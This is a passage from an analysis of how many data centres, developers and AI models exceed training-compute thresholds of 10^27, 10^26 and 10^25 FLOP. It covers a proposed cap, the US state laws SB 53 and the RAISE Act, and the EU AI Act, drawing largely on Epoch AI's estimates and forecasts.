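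Twenty of the 25 sites come from Epoch AI's June 2026 list. A September copy of its dataset, republished by Globaia (2026), adds Meta's sites at Eagle Mountain and Huntsville. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* adds Lake Mariner, Aiken and Los Lunas, which passed the threshold in October and November. The table uses later figures where they exist, but many smaller sites still have June figures and may have grown since. Epoch AI guessed some of the users, because cloud companies and their customers often keep these arrangements secret.

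**Known sites above 130,000 H100e, 2026 (in the United States unless marked)**

| Site | Chip owner | User | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |
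| Pryor (North) | Google | Not listed | 637,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya (Malaysia) | Unknown | Unknown | 584,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 | 293,000 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |
| Columbus | Google | Not listed | 220,000 |
| Madison Mega Site | Amazon | Anthropic | 210,000 |
| New Albany | Google | Not listed | 210,000 |
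| Goodyear | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 210,000 |
| Jeffersonville | Meta | Meta | 200,000 |
| Ridgeland | Amazon | Anthropic | 170,000 |
| Kuna | Meta | Meta | 170,000 |
| Temple | Meta | Meta | 170,000 |
| Huntsville | Meta | Meta | 167,000 |
| Council Bluffs (East) | Google | Not listed | 160,000 |
| Project Osmium | Microsoft | OpenAI | 156,000 |
| Eagle Mountain | Meta | Meta | 151,000 |
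| Aiken | Meta | Meta | 147,000 |
| Omaha | Google | Not listed | 140,000 |
| Los Lunas | Meta | Meta | 134,000 |

Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon own the chips at 20 of the 25 sites. The 25 sites together hold about 9.7 million H100e, roughly a fifth of what the industry would have sold by December 2026 at recent growth rates.

The smaller sites may not be above the line. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its estimates of a site's electrical power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimates of computing power are no more accurate than that, ten of the 25 sites might be below 130,000.

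The list probably also leaves out some sites that belong on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing power in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Coverage is weakest for sites below about 100 megawatts. With the newest chips, 130,000 H100e need only about 95 to 115 megawatts, so a site just over that threshold is about as small as Epoch AI can reliably find. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to identify because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Coverage of China is especially poor. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September dataset were Chinese.

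In June, Epoch AI expected eight more sites to pass the threshold by early December. Seven are in the United States. The eighth is OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 owns the chips and Epoch AI expected 250,000 H100e. If all eight opened on time, at least 33 sites in three countries are now above the threshold.

Aguirre would begin international talks with China and other countries that can manufacture advanced chips. Malaysia and the Emirates, the only two foreign hosts on this extended list, do not make such chips, so they would probably join later. He would encourage countries like these to join by restricting exports of advanced hardware to those that stay out.

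### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger data centre's capacity at 81,000 H100e. At 50% utilisation, it would need about 144 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, so it could reach the cap within 180 days but not within 90.

Epoch AI expects another building to bring the site to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026, which would cut the time needed to reach 10^27 FLOP to about 112 days. It expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which would cut the time to 83 days and add Horinger to the list.

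These times assume that Huawei's Ascend chips perform as rated, which is doubtful for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. If these problems halved utilisation, the run would take about 290 days instead of 144. Training at 16-bit precision would also double the time. The chips are also split between two zones of the campus, and the larger zone, with about 62,000 H100e, would need about 190 days by itself.

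Estimates for Chinese sites can change sharply when analysts revise which chips they think a site uses. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 after concluding that the site's chips included 83,600 H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. Alibaba's Zhangbei site was right at the threshold in the June list, with 130,000 H100e. By September the estimate was 32,000, from about 213,000 H20s. An inspector who counted the chips without checking the model would have ranked Zhangbei among the world's largest sites.

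### Training runs spread over several sites

A site above the line may not contain a single cluster above it. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Microsoft's Project Osmium in Iowa has 156,000 H100e in four buildings, but this total spans three generations of Nvidia chips, installed between 2021 and 2025. The newest generation provides only about 115,000 H100e. Microsoft would have to either combine old and new chips in one run, which is awkward because slower chips tend to hold back the rest, or accept a run of more than 90 days.

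Developers can also link sites that are individually too small. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus for the industry, and cites Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Google's site at Papillion, just outside Omaha, has about 80,000 H100e and is not in the table. Together with the neighbouring sites at Omaha and Council Bluffs, it would form a group with about 380,000 H100e.

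If a developer can split a run evenly between two sites, each needs only 65,000 H100e. A single site of that size is also enough if the developer trains for 180 days. At least nine more documented sites are that large, including Horinger and an Oracle site at Batam in Indonesia. Under the same cap, lowering the inspection threshold to 65,000 H100e would therefore raise the number of known sites to inspect from 25 to at least 34, and the number of host states from two to four.

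## The 10^26 FLOP line in US rules

American officials and legislators have repeatedly set thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the level in Aguirre's proposal. These rules, whether in force or proposed, require reporting rather than cap compute, so an estimate of how many companies must report is only an indirect guide to how many a ban at the same level would stop.

President Biden introduced the line in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the line now remains mainly in state law.

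**Main US rules with a line at 10^26 FLOP, December 2026**

| Rule | Second test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department reporting rule (proposed 2024) | None, but a separate line for clusters | Never made final |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

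The AI Diffusion Framework, an export policy from January 2025, also used the line, to identify "controlled models", according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May.

### The Commerce Department's estimate

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone who possessed a very large computing cluster. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for collecting them (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if it was using more than 10^26 operations to train a model or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then have asked about the company's security, its safety tests and who held the model's parameters. Under the proposal, a separate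 survey would have covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the order set a lower line of 10^23 operations.

The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its lines. The range starts at zero because the Bureau believed that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The range is surprisingly wide, given that the Bureau had sent developers a compulsory survey eight months earlier. But American agencies have to consider whether a new rule would burden small businesses, and the Bureau only needed the estimate to show that the companies concerned were few and rich. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

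The figure of 15 covers chip owners as well as developers. The proposal would have required a report on any cluster with a fast internal network and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, excluding sparsity. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed at 8-bit precision, and at 50% utilisation they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. With 90 days, 13,000 would be enough. A cloud company with 30,000 H100s could therefore have rented them out for a training run above the line without having to report its cluster, though the developer would have had to report the run.

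If the rule had survived, ten companies would very probably be reporting now, assuming that the networks at their sites are fast enough to qualify. At least eight chip owners have a known American site with more than 50,000 H100e: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent whole campuses, would very probably have to report as well. The Bureau's upper figure would still have been about right two years later, even though the industry's stock of chips had grown several times over.

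The rule would have applied only to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in Malaysia. The Bureau expected to update the line as technology advanced, which could have limited the number of companies the rule covered.

### The two state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from scores for its attempts). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the law can apply to a company months before its model passes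 10^26 operations.

Many companies download a model that someone else trained and adapt it with a little more training. If the original model was above 10^26 FLOP, the adapted version presumably is too. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so it appears to exclude a company that adds only a little. Without that wording, one openly available model above the line could have turned thousands of its users into frontier developers.

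New York took longer to settle its law. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and she signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text from the New York State Senate copies California's definitions almost word for word. It applies to frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it could reach a foreign developer that the federal proposal would have missed. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, but this probably makes no difference at 10^26 FLOP, because a single run needs at least 13,000 H100s.

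Neither state has an automatic mechanism for raising the line. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed this power, according to a California Legislature analysis. Until legislators change the line, it will cover more developers as the cost of computing falls.

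The duties attached to the line may grow sooner. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown of models, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

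The federal government could undo these rules. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard. Congress could also set a different compute threshold. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that would reportedly treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) relies on a single post by Sacks, so it is weak evidence of what the draft contains.

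### How a revenue test changes the number bound

Both state laws divide frontier developers into two groups. In California, every developer above the line must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

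Suppose eight developers have trained models above 10^26 FLOP and three of them have revenue below $500 million. All eight must report incidents, but only five must publish a safety plan. If the legislature removed the revenue test, all eight would have to publish one, with no change to the compute line. California's legislators did the opposite late in the bill's passage, when they limited the safety-plan duty to large developers.

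A company can also move from one group to the other without training anything. The $500 million threshold counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, for example, made xAI a large developer whatever its own sales were, because SpaceX takes in billions of dollars a year. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that affiliates might include major investors. As the law is worded, this should apply only to investors with control, so a start-up with many minority shareholders would be judged on its own revenue.

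The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and kept the 10^26 line.

The two tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up with no revenue that spent $150 million on training would have been a large developer under the original test, but is not one under the new test. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model for $60 million would be a large developer only under the new test.

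A run above 10^26 FLOP can cost less than $100 million. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the installed price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000 and assumes hardware loses 36% of its value each year. At the midpoint of that range, the 13,000 chips for an efficient 90-day run cost about $470 million and lose about $40 million of their value during the run. If an inefficient developer needed 65,000 chips, they would lose about $210 million. Electricity and a cloud company's profit margin would add to both figures. An efficient developer might therefore have crossed 10^26 FLOP without being covered by the original law, and more would have done so each year as chips became cheaper.

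A revenue test makes sense in a disclosure law, since writing safety plans burdens small companies more, but it would leave a gap in a compute cap. A model trained by a company with no sales is as capable as one Google trains with the same methods and compute, and according to SB 53's preamble, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports a California bill, dated 7 December 2026, to limit the compute that large frontier developers use to build more capable systems. If the bill keeps SB 53's definition of "large", a well-funded start-up with little revenue could legally train a model that OpenAI could not.

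### Developers known to be above the line

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article wrongly states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 crossed the threshold in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and Grok 4 later reached about five times the threshold. The estimate of five to eight may still be reasonable as a count of rich companies that train large models, but it cannot be a count of developers known to have crossed the threshold.

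The better-documented count is smaller, at two named developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts believed only a few models were above the line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably cross it soon.

The true number is probably higher now, judging by developers' hardware. An efficient 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 13,000 H100e, less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had in December 2025 and about 2% of SpaceXAI's. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta fall between those two. Even an inefficient run would take only about a tenth of SpaceXAI's chips. It would be surprising if any of the five had stayed below 10^26 FLOP throughout 2026, though few of them publish the figures needed to confirm this.

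New York should soon have a better list of large frontier developers. From January 2027, each must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and must be renewed at least every two years. Developers also pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs, so a company that stays off the list makes its competitors pay more and gives them a reason to report it.

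The Commerce Department's estimate of up to 15 companies included some that only owned chips, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The state laws impose no requirements on a company for owning a cluster, however large. This difference in scope could account for most of the gap between 15 and five to eight.

The line also leaves out some developers whose models worry safety testers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models were below the line in October 2025, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

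### Epoch AI's forecast of models above the line

In May 2025 Epoch AI's median forecast was that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030.

The forecast has six inputs. Three describe the largest training run of each year: the cost of its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. The fourth and fifth are the number of notable models released each year and the number trained with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. The sixth is the historical spread of training compute across models of all sizes. Epoch AI combines these inputs in four steps.

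1. It estimates the largest run by multiplying hardware cost, speed per dollar and duration. For early 2025 it starts from about $3 billion and 100 days. At $36,000 per installed H100 and 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that gives about 83,000 chips and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. It takes notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expresses each one's compute as a fraction of the largest run at the time. The result is a distribution with a few models near the top and many far below.
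3. It reshapes the top of this distribution to match the number of models it expects near the largest run, while keeping the total number of models the same.
4. It draws one value at random for each notable model expected that year and counts how many are above the line. If the largest run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, for example, every model drawn at more than 5% of it counts. The yearly counts then add up to a running total.

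The money, the number of models and the number near the top differ between the scenarios. Uncertainty about the other three inputs produces a range within each scenario.

**Epoch AI's three scenarios**

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
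| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario deserves less weight than the other two. Epoch AI checked its projections by estimating how much electricity all the training would need. The first estimates were so high that it cut the assumed hardware cost of the largest run in 2030 by about a third in the median scenario and half in the aggressive one. The table shows the reduced figures. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, when Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to need around 100. It calls this plausible but unlikely. The conservative scenario is also somewhat artificial, because it combines a stall in investment with very few developers near the top.

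Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high compute levels, with an average error of five models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These are decent results for a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT. But the test extended the historical trend in training compute instead of deriving it from investment, so it provides little evidence on whether the spending assumptions are sound.

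For the next few years, the forecast depends most on how many models come close to the largest run. By 2030 the total number of models matters more, because 10^26 FLOP will be an ordinary amount of compute by then. Replacing the 2010 historical distribution with the 2017 one can also change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

### The forecast against later evidence

There seems to be no public count of models above 10^26 FLOP for late 2026 to compare with the forecast of 30. Indirect evidence suggests that the median scenario was too high, at least for models whose size outsiders can estimate.

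The forecast predicted about 10 models by the start of 2026, but three months before then the Carnegie Endowment's analysts knew of only a few. The forecast also predicted that models above 10^27 FLOP would appear about a year after the first one above 10^26, which means early 2026, but no model above 10^27 is publicly known.

If the largest run grew more slowly, the count would be considerably lower. The median scenario implies about seven models a year in 2025 and 2026 with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. If the largest run had stayed at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model would need more than 20% of that compute to be above the line, so at most about 14 models would exceed it over the two years. That is much closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to 30.

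Secrecy could explain some of the shortfall. When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI uses its test scores instead. This works reasonably well for finding models above 10^25 FLOP but poorly for telling 8 × 10^25 from 2 × 10^26, because better training methods can raise scores as much as extra compute does. The real total by the start of 2027 could be 30 without anyone outside the developers being able to show it.

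### Why there are more models than developers

A developer that trains a new model every six months adds two models a year to the total but still counts as one developer. If 30 models were above the line and five to eight developers had trained them, each would have trained about four to six on average. Epoch AI's conservative scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, and still reaches a total of 61 models by 2030. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers, but listed it as a subject for later work.

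Epoch AI keeps its model count down by counting only distinct large training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The state laws require a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of one. One base model could therefore lead to several reports, and a regulator could receive many more reports than Epoch AI counts models.

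The forecast also counts only notable models, which matters more as the largest training runs move further above the line. In 2025 a model above 10^26 FLOP was almost certain to be notable. But under Epoch AI's median assumptions, the largest run of 2030 would use more than a thousand times that much compute. Epoch AI warns that the total number of models that far below the largest could be at least four times the number of notable ones. The 235 models projected for 2030 might then be closer to a thousand, and some would come from developers not now considered to be at the frontier.

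Under a reporting law, the number of models determines how many transparency reports the state must read, and the number of developers determines how many safety plans. A cap would also require a count of the clusters that could be used to break it.

### What a ban at 10^26 FLOP would add

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would also apply to chip owners that the state laws don't cover. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have formed at most about 1,500 clusters of 13,000 H100e each. The real number was lower, but certainly far above five to eight. Chinese companies owned enough chips for up to about 80 such clusters, not counting smuggled chips.

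Sites that would be marginal under a cap at 10^27 FLOP could easily exceed 10^26. Huawei's Horinger data centre could reach 10^26 in about 14 days. The large site in Johor Bahru would need about two days if a developer could use all of it. Abu Dhabi's government-backed cloud, with about 10,000 H100e, would need 117 days, which is just outside the 90-day convention but easily feasible for a developer willing to train for longer.

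Inspectors would also have to find much smaller buildings. With the newest chips, 13,000 H100e draw roughly 10 to 12 megawatts, about a tenth of the size at which Epoch AI's coverage of data centres starts to weaken. At least 34 known sites hold 65,000 H100e or more, enough for even an inefficient developer to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The number of sites with between 13,000 and 65,000 is much less certain. To count them, a government would probably have to require chip owners to declare them, as the Commerce Department proposed to do for clusters about four times as large as the smallest of these.

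## The 10^25 FLOP line in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its line at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in the California and New York laws. An efficient developer can reach it in 90 days with about 1,300 H100s. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, has probably reached it. The Act attaches duties to models above the line but does not ban them.

### Who must notify, and how a provider can object

The duties fall on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The Act does not apply to a model that a company trains and offers only in China, as Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

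Under the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a general-purpose model enters the top category, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model above the compute line meets the first condition, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise.

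The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the line, or after learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the deadline may fall before training ends. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider hasn't reported, it can put the model in the category itself.

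When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, it might claim that it trained the model so inefficiently that newer models outperform it with a third of the compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, could enter the category only through designation. The Commission may make little use of this route for now. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation.

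Providers in the category must evaluate their models and test them adversarially by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exemption suits a law about products, but a cap with the same exemption would let a company train a model of any size as long as it kept the model in its own laboratory.

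### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

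On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and so sees such letters. To send those questions, the Office must have some working idea of which providers are in the category, but it has not published their names.

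Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name them either. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests about security and safety. The Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them, so a list of recipients would not include every such developer. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but the copyright rules also apply to general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP.

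*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, who object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check compute claims itself. Relying on declarations would be a more serious problem under a cap, because a developer that understated its compute would escape a ban rather than just some testing and paperwork.

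Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the best available count is still one that outsiders made in 2025.

### The 33 models that Epoch AI found

In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and found 33. It reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three known to have used that much compute, and checked Chinese leaderboards and the most popular large models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

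The 33 models came from 12 developers in four countries.

**Developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025**

| Developer | Country | Models | Highest numerical estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
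| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI and Google may have trained larger models than the table shows, since Epoch AI gives no figure for several of their newer ones. Microsoft is missing from the table, although Epoch AI examined its releases thoroughly.

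The strength of the evidence varies by model. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Inflection reported using exactly 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2. For that model's successor, the company said only that training had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless put the successor at 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that a better model had probably not used less compute than its predecessor.

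Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 30% error that the Commission tolerates could put them below the line. Inflection, Huawei and Saudi Aramco have no models in the table above this range. If all their models were below the line, nine developers would remain and Saudi Arabia would drop off the list of countries.

The count could equally be too low. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out. Some had estimated ranges that included the threshold. For others, the developer had disclosed almost nothing but ranked well on leaderboards and had plenty of chips. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55.

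Fewer than 33 of these models are subject to the Act's duties today. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Meta was still training one of its two models when Epoch AI counted it. Three others (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video, and Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether such models are "general-purpose" in the Act's sense.

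### How test scores can reveal training compute

When a language model's developer disclosed too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which tend to rise with compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knew, and then read off the compute that matched the model's score. A model usually has scores on several benchmarks, so the final estimate is the median of the results.

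Because training methods improve, a 2025 model can match a 2023 model's score with much less compute, so a curve based on old models would overestimate the new model's compute. Epoch AI therefore left out known models that used compute less efficiently than Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the curve for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain part of their performance by computing for longer when they answer. It still listed o1 because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which was already above the line.

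To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model or family at a time and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Given an error of that size, a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is probably still above the 10^25 line, but one estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, may not be.

In two of the published tests, the method placed a model above the Act's line when its actual training compute was below it. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. No model above the line was estimated to be below it. The sample is small, but it suggests that counts based on test scores may be slightly too high near the line.

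Video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took just under 10^25 FLOP to train. Viewers preferred Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both developers had ample hardware, so Epoch AI listed the two models as probably above the line. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model above the line.

### The count since mid-2025

Epoch AI knew of 24 models above the line at the end of 2024, so its total rose by nine in about half a year. At that rate, the total would be about 60 by December 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 for the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 51 to 119. The number of models that outsiders could identify seems likely to be between 50 and 80, though nobody appears to have published a full count.

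Grok 4 is a certain addition, since its training used 50 times as much compute as the line. Nearly all the flagship models that the five leading American developers have released since then must be above the line too. SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five in December 2025, and an efficient run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 0.2% of them.

The number of developers has probably grown more slowly than the number of models. The 12 developers in the table averaged 2.75 models each. At that rate, 60 models would come from about 22 developers. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the 33 models and release new ones faster than new developers appear, so the number may be nearer 15.

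### Who else has 1,300 H100s

Many more organisations have the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP than have carried one out. At the price Indosat paid in Indonesia, the chips for such a run would cost about $23 million. They would fill just over seven server racks and draw about a megawatt, a hundredth of the level at which Epoch AI's coverage of data centres starts to weaken.

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have formed at most about 15,000 clusters of this size, though the real number was far lower. The owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other" had more than 4 million H100e. If a tenth of that was in clusters averaging 2,000 H100e, those owners would have had about 200 clusters able to reach the line. The tenth is a guess, but almost any reasonable share would give at least several dozen clusters.

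State projects are among the clearest cases of developers that could reach the Act's line. Abu Dhabi's government-backed cloud has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips and could reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. Public supercomputers in Germany (JUPITER), Switzerland (Alps) and Britain (Isambard-AI) each have thousands of H100-generation chips. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre used Alps to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the Act's line. A second version trained on twice the data would exceed it.

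A university without a national machine is in a much weaker position. If the University of Cape Town spent its whole $4.2 million grant on Blackwell chips at Indosat's price, it would have about 240 H100e and need about 16 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

SK Telecom's 1,500 H100 equivalents could in principle reach 10^25 FLOP in 77 days. The same run would take eight to 13 months at the utilisation the South Korean project seems to have achieved.

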